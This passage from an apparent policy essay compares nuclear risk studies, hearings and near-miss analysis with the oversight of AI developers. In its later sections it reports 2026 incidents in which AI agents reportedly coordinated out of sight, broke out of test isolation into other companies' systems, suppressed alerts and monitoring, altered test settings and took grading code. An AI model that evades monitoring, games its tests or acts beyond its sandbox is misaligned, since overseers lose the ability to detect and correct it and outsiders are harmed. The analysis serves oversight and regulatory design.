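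Unlike a nuclear hearing, a lawsuit of this kind can go ahead when there is no licence to contest, and a judge can order a company to change something and punish it for disobeying. But the attorney general chose when to sue and what to ask for, and he did so after the agents had attacked another company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed signs of their escape for weeks and found out only when Hugging Face told it. If an earlier risk study had said that staff would notice an escaped agent within an hour, somebody with a right to contest the study could have asked for the evidence in the spring.

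### Does a right to contest make studies better?

The case for intervention is partly that opponents have a stronger motive to keep asking about the weakest assumption. A company's own reviewers usually want to keep their jobs, and a regulator has to keep working with the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found Japan's nuclear industry complied with formal procedures before the Fukushima accident while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. An opponent at a hearing would at least have tried to put that knowledge on the record.

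One objection to a right to contest the studies is the delay and cost, which the NRC has spent decades trying to reduce. I worry more that a company expecting a hostile lawyer to read its study may write less, hedge more, and avoid looking for problems it would have to disclose. Plant owners reported their plants' weaknesses in studies that nobody could directly challenge at a hearing, and perhaps some would have been less frank if anyone could.

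Indian Point only partly supports that fear. Its owners finished their PRA knowing that a board would hear arguments about it, and they still reported a chance of a meltdown at Unit 2 nearly five times as high as the NRC's later benchmark. But they held back their rebuttals. One proceeding can't show how most companies would behave, but it suggests that companies may be more guarded about the argument over a study than about the study itself.

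California's suit against OpenAI gives developers a new reason to be cautious about what they publish, because it draws on useful information that the company itself released. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

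Kierans and colleagues argue that good records should help a careful developer in court. American judges decide negligence by asking what was reasonable, which can mean doing more than the industry usually does. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one either. A developer that had studied a risk and acted on the result could use its study to show that it had been reasonable. They also cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers that suggest thorough records can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability.

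That argument works best for a company that fixes what it finds. If the study identifies a shared signal in March and the company still hasn't separated it when an agent escapes in July, the plaintiff will use the study as leading evidence. That may be good for the public, provided the company doesn't respond by looking less carefully next time. A law could reduce that temptation by limiting penalties for weaknesses that a company reported promptly and repaired on schedule, while keeping full penalties for those it hid or ignored.

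### Three substitutes for a hearing

An AI regulator could get some of the benefits of intervention without a licence or a trial.

| | Who can use it | What they see | What happens next | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment period | Anyone | The published summary | The developer must reply to serious objections | Commenters can't check the reply |
| Cleared reviewer | A few approved experts | The full study | They publish their findings without the dangerous details | The public has to trust them |
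| Petition | Anyone with a specific, supported claim | The published summary, and perhaps more under a non-disclosure agreement | The regulator must investigate or explain its refusal | The regulator may refuse too easily |

A comment period is the least burdensome option, and the NRC took comments on its draft instructions in 1989. The duty to reply matters more than the chance to comment, because without it a company could acknowledge the comments and change nothing. The regulator would also need protection from thousands of machine-written comments. It could borrow the tests for a contention and require a reply only when a comment identifies a passage, gives evidence that it is wrong, and explains how the mistake could change a conclusion or a repair.

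Suppose a developer reports three independent safeguards against an unstopped agent. A commenter reads an old engineering blog post and notices that the alarm and the automatic pause seem to use the same signal. The developer replies that it separated them last year. The commenter can't tell whether this is true, and more rounds of comments won't help.

A cleared reviewer with access to the full study, in a role like METR's at Anthropic, could check the current wiring and state publicly in one sentence whether the reply was correct, without revealing how the system works. To make the reviewers harder to capture, the regulator could let public-interest groups nominate some of them and give every reviewer the right to publish a disagreement with the others.

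The two together might take three months, with a month each for comments, replies and checking. That would be too slow to stop most releases, but it would fit easily between one annual study and the next. The NRC's target for its simplest hearings is six months, twice as long, and those cases already have a board, a rulebook and lawyers who know it.

A petition right would cover problems that arise between studies or that the study left out. Anyone with evidence that a developer had stopped monitoring its agents at weekends, for example, could ask the regulator to require a supplement to the study. The petitioner wouldn't have to live near a facility or show a personal injury. The regulator would have perhaps 60 days to grant the request or publish its reasons for refusing, and it could ask a small panel to hear both sides if the facts were in serious dispute.

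The law should also let a court review a refusal, or at least a failure to answer. Section 2.206 is weak mainly because the NRC's staff can reject a petition and the petitioner usually has no further recourse. Indian Point got its board only because the commissioners decided to go further than their staff had. People who petition an AI regulator shouldn't have to depend on that kind of discretion.

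## Checking the studies against real events

Reactor cores melt too rarely for anyone to check a study's total risk estimate against actual meltdowns, but near misses are more common. Since 1979 the NRC has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which looks for events that removed some of a plant's safeguards against core damage and estimates how close each event came to causing it. The Lewis group had recommended this kind of analysis in its 1978 review of WASH-1400.

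One of the best arguments for the programme is an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, before the programme began. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve there opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a valve with the same job stuck open in the accident at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Analysts later estimated a one in 1,000 chance that the Davis-Besse event would have damaged the core, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

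### How the NRC scores a near miss

That figure is a conditional core damage probability, meaning the chance that an event would have gone on to damage the core, given what had already failed. An analyst works it out roughly like this:

1. Read the owner's report and list everything that was broken, switched off or done wrong at the time, whether or not anybody was at fault.
2. Find the same equipment and actions in the NRC's own risk model of the plant.
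3. Set the starting event to "happened" and each failed safeguard to "failed", which gives them all a probability of 1.
4. Leave the other safeguards at their usual chance of failing, even if they worked on the day, and recalculate.

Take the plant from the blackout example. It loses the grid, one diesel generator fails to start, and the other works. If the generators fail independently, the conditional core damage probability is

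1 × 1 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006.

If 5 per cent of generator failures also disable the other generator, the second generator's chance of failing rises to about 8 per cent, and the result rises to 0.016.

Often nothing happens except that somebody finds a broken part. The analyst then calculates how much the part's failure raised the probability of core damage while it was broken. Suppose a test reveals that one generator could not have run for the past 30 days. The increase is

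0.05 × 30/365 × (0.03 × 0.2 − 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.2) = 0.000024.

If the crew had taken the second generator out of service for maintenance on five of those days, the increase would be about 0.00016, more than six times as large. Analysts would miss this if they looked at each outage separately, so they search the plant's other reports for overlapping outages.

An event is a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if either is at least one in 1,000. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the precursor threshold can be higher for events that shut down a reactor, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana in March 2024 scored 6 in a million but didn't count as a precursor, because the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million.

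The Waterford figures come from Hunter (2025), *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. Plant owners filed 165 event reports that year, and 24 warranted further analysis. The NRC identified ten precursors, six of which involved emergency diesel generators. All ten were far below the threshold for a significant precursor. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list, which runs to July 2024, was at Davis-Besse in 2002. The plant had a corroded reactor vessel head, debris that could have blocked its emergency water supply, and pumps that might have failed as a result. Analysts estimated the combined risk from the three problems at 6 in 1,000.

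### Comparing near misses with predictions

Analysts can also use these figures to test the core damage frequency, F, that the plant studies predict. Over T reactor-years, the events that start accidents should happen about as often as predicted, and each contributes its conditional probability, c. If the studies are right, then on average

c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>3</sub> + … = F × T.

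Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years, and their studies predict an average of 5 core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. The expected number of accidents is then 0.00005 × 1,000 = 0.05. Over the same ten years, analysts find one near miss with a 0.02 conditional probability of core damage, five with 0.002 each and 50 with 0.0001 each. These probabilities add up to 0.035, which is close to 0.05 for figures this rough. If they had added up to 0.5, the studies would probably have been too optimistic.

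American reactors ran for roughly 400 reactor-years between 1969 and 1979, so Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt per 17,000 reactor-years implied about 0.024 core melts in that period. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama had a 0.4 probability of leading to a core melt, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California had a 0.3 probability. These two near misses alone add up to 0.7, about 30 times the prediction, without counting Three Mile Island, where the core actually melted.

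But the sum is likely to be too high, because step 4 counts some of the risk twice. In the blackout example, a generator that fails counts as 1, and one that works still counts as 0.03. Averaged over many grid failures, each generator contributes

0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.059,

which is nearly double its true failure rate. With two generators, the sum comes out almost four times too high even if the model is perfect. Adding up both kinds of precursor makes this worse. A broken generator gets a score for the grid failure that might have happened, and a grid failure gets a score for the generators that might have broken. Some omissions work in the other direction, since owners often don't have to report the failure of one pump when a duplicate was available.

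The check also isn't independent of the studies. The NRC uses the same kind of event trees and fault trees as the owners, and its staff compared the two sets of models in detail and corrected the NRC's. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) reports that the resulting core damage frequencies differed by no more than 15 to 20 per cent. This agreement is reassuring about careless mistakes, but if both models omit the same accident sequence, the score for a near miss will omit it too. Reyes calls the programme only a "partial check" on the accident scenarios that PRAs rank highest.

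Repairs also complicate the comparison. A document in the NRC's files on the early precursor work notes that owners fix the problems an event exposes, so failure rates from one decade may be a poor guide to the next. It recommends caution in any comparison of precursor figures with PRAs.

### What the checks revealed

The Browns Ferry fire shows how much a risk estimate can depend on who makes it. In March 1975 an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to a tray of cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling, and operators kept the reactor cool with pumps meant for other jobs. According to a 2017 article by Lochbaum, industry analysts rechecked the NRC's 52 most important events from 1969 to 1979 and put the risk from the fire at less than 1 per cent of the NRC's figure, or below about 0.004.

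The core's survival doesn't help much in choosing between the NRC's figure and the industry's, because survival was likely on both, with a 60 per cent chance on the NRC's and a better than 99 per cent chance on the industry's. But the choice largely determines how accurate Rasmussen's estimate appears. In every case except Three Mile Island, the industry's figure was less than 7 per cent of the NRC's. On the industry's numbers, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco together add up to less than 0.025, which is about what Rasmussen's team predicted for all accidents. Only Three Mile Island would then count strongly against the estimate.

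Lochbaum also looked at ten serious violations since 2000. The industry's estimates averaged 12.7 per cent of the NRC's, compared with 11.8 per cent for the ten most important events of the 1970s, and he concluded that the gap had hardly narrowed. But the earlier average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides naturally gave 100 per cent. The other nine averaged

(10 × 11.8 − 100) / 9 = 2 per cent.

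So the gap fell from about fiftyfold to about eightfold. Lochbaum also chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, which would make the NRC's figures look high even if both sides' errors were random.

An eightfold disagreement is still large for people whose models gave similar totals for whole plants. Analysts can presumably agree about a plant in general but disagree about how long a particular pump was broken, or whether the crew could have fixed it in time.

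A second check concerned human error. In February 2000, researchers at a national laboratory in Idaho reported on 20 operating events. On average, human performance accounted for more than 90 per cent of the amount by which an event raised the probability of core damage. In the plant studies, it accounted for only 5 to 8 per cent of risk. Lochbaum quoted the finding as evidence that the studies underestimated how many mistakes workers would make.

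The two percentages don't measure the same thing, though. For the NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (final version, March 2002), researchers reviewed 48 events and dropped 11 in which people had played no part, so their sample was bound to show a large human share. The plant studies also count some human error as equipment failure. If a mechanic fits a bearing badly and the pump later breaks, a PRA may record only a pump failure. The researchers said nobody knew what share of equipment failures had a human cause.

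The summary of the final version gives a lower average of 62 per cent, which seems too low given the report's table. Of the 23 events with calculated risks, the table lists at least 18 at 100 per cent, so the average should be at least 78 per cent even if people contributed nothing to the other five. Whichever average is right, people contributed heavily to these events, but the studies probably didn't understate human error by anywhere near a factor of ten.

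The kinds of error are more useful than the percentage. The researchers found 270 errors in 37 events. Errors made before an event, in design, maintenance or operations, outnumbered those made while responding to it by four to one. In 41 per cent of the events, the plant had failed to act on a bad trend, an industry notice or a design problem. Operators brought the plant safely under control in every event, but the researchers didn't count this in their favour.

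The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied to Lochbaum that plant estimates were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than estimates based on experience. It added that many experts thought PRAs gave operators too little credit. This reasonably answers the charge that the studies were always too optimistic, but errors in both directions could still mislead an owner who used a study to choose repairs. If a study overstates one danger tenfold and understates another tenfold, its total may be about right while its ranking of the dangers is badly wrong.

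### The AI break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that August. OpenAI's account of what happened on its research computers appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). These two sources and the allegations in California's lawsuit provide enough information for the first step of a precursor analysis, listing what failed and what worked.

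| Safeguard | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Keeping the agents apart | Failed. About 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved |
| Keeping the test away from real systems | Failed. The agents reached Hugging Face |
| The agents' own restraint | Failed in about 700 agents. The other 500 or so did not join the attack |
| Protecting OpenAI's research computers | Failed on 19 July, when five agents ran commands there, changed test settings and took private grading code |
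| OpenAI's monitoring | Failed for weeks, according to California |
| Hugging Face's detection | Held, but only after the break-in. California says Hugging Face alerted OpenAI |
| Records of the agents' behaviour | Held well enough for METR to reconstruct much of what they did |

The last two helped people discover and understand the attack, but neither prevented it. If California is right, OpenAI relied on its victim's alarm, and no study of OpenAI's own safeguards should have depended on that alarm.

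OpenAI had already reported a smaller incident that followed the same path. Its *o1 System Card* of September 2024 describes a hacking test in which a configuration error let a model reach the system that ran the test, and the model used that access to get the answer. Like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the event did no harm but pointed to a weakness that later mattered a great deal. No published assessment seems to have foreseen hundreds of agents cooperating, but an engineer drawing an event tree in 2024 would have had good reason to ask what barriers separated a test from the outside world.

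Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their environment was real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

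These tests had a common-cause weakness. The isolation of the test and the model's tendency to avoid attacking real people should both have protected outsiders. But telling a model that nothing around it is real weakens the second safeguard, and the statement is true only while the isolation works. When the isolation failed, the model was still acting on a statement that was no longer true.

Meta and Google had similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). All of these incidents meet the sample scope's definition of an "unstopped agent", so they are accidents rather than precursors, and a regulator could count them directly. If six developers had each estimated one such accident in 1,250 years, the expected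 total across all six would be 6/1,250 per year, or about 0.005. Four companies had at least one within a few months. No developer could plausibly defend that estimate afterwards, and rejecting it wouldn't require a conditional probability.

It is much harder to say how close any of these incidents came to a catastrophe. At Browns Ferry, analysts could list the pumps that still worked and look up how often such pumps fail. For the break-in at Hugging Face, there is no agreed list of what would have had to go wrong next. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. An analyst would have to estimate the chance that a similar group of agents would pursue a more harmful goal, that they could achieve it, and that nobody would intervene. Two teams with a plant's drawings produced estimates for Browns Ferry that differed a hundredfold, so a single published figure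 for an AI incident would suggest far more knowledge than anyone has.

AI researchers can repeat part of an incident, which nuclear engineers could not do with the Browns Ferry fire. In a separate test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Replays can measure how often a model attacks once its isolation has failed, but they can't show how quickly a company's staff would have noticed. They may also become less reliable, because newer Claude models more often said they were being tested.

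A regulator could therefore publish the measured rate for the model's step and a plain list of the remaining safeguards, and leave them unmultiplied.

### What the law requires developers to report

The precursor programme depends on compulsory reports. A plant owner generally has 60 days to report an event, and must also report a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. The AI rules set shorter deadlines but mostly require a report only after more serious consequences.

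| | What to report | Deadline | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear plants | Shutdowns, failures and conditions that could have disabled a safety system | 60 days | The NRC, which publishes most reports |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New York's new AI office |
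| EU Code | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One is tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and another is losing control of a model, but each counts only if it causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, the only one that can apply before any harm occurs, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to bring it out.

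The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met that fourth definition, and lawyers could argue about almost every part of the definition. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse injured nobody either. A law meant to catch precursors should require a report whenever a safeguard that the developer's study relied on fails during real work or testing, whatever the consequences. The EU Code comes closer to this, because its category of cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

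From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incident reports, but it will combine them and leave out the companies' names. The NRC, by contrast, names the plant, gives its owner 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis, and then usually publishes the analysis. It also keeps a searchable public database and released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. An anonymous summary would not show that Davis-Besse appears seven times in the list of significant precursors, more than any other plant.

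Some details would have to stay private. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP)* (Travers, 2003) reports that the NRC stopped issuing precursor analyses after the attacks of September 2001 and resumed sending them to plant owners in June 2002. In 2003, the NRC was still deciding what the public could see. An AI regulator could withhold the method of an attack and still name the company, the safeguards that failed, and how long it took anyone to notice.

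Each entry should also record whether the developer's latest risk study listed the path the event took, whether the safeguards the developer relied on in the study worked, and whether staff noticed the problem as quickly as the developer predicted. A regulator can check these points without a risk model. A developer whose study is repeatedly wrong about them should have to explain why the rest of the study is credible.

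The number of incidents would be a poor measure of progress. Reyes found that the rate of the least serious nuclear precursors rose between 1993 and 2004, but attributed 20 of them to better models and a broader search, and three to the 2003 blackout in the north-east. A developer that improves its monitoring will probably report more incidents too. Incidents also differ greatly in severity. Hunter found that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 made up about 65 per cent of their total risk. An AI regulator could rank incidents by how many independent safeguards remained, and discuss the worst few in detail.

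### When reporting is expensive

A developer that reports an incident may be handing evidence to a plaintiff, as OpenAI found when California sued it. Suppose an incident would cost the company L in lawsuits and lost business once it became known, the chance that it would come out anyway is d, and the penalty for hiding it is P. Looking only at money, the company should report it if L is less than d × (L + P), which means that

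P > L × (1 − d) / d.

Suppose L is $50 million. If the victim is another company, which will almost certainly complain, d might be 99 per cent, and a penalty of about $500,000 is enough. If the incident happened entirely inside the developer and d is only 20 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million could therefore be adequate for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face and far too low for an agent that quietly turned off its own monitoring.

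The nuclear programme reduces L a little by separating analysis from blame. In 1998 the Commission told its staff to keep the work independent of licensing, and analysts score events even when nobody broke a rule. But the separation is incomplete, since eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings, which concern owners' failings.

Plant owners report failures anyway, probably in part because the NRC stations inspectors at every plant and a hidden failure has a good chance of being discovered. An AI regulator could raise the chance of discovery at AI developers by giving its inspectors direct access to the developers' incident logs. If this raised d from 20 to 90 per cent, the penalty needed in the example would fall from $200 million to less than $6 million.
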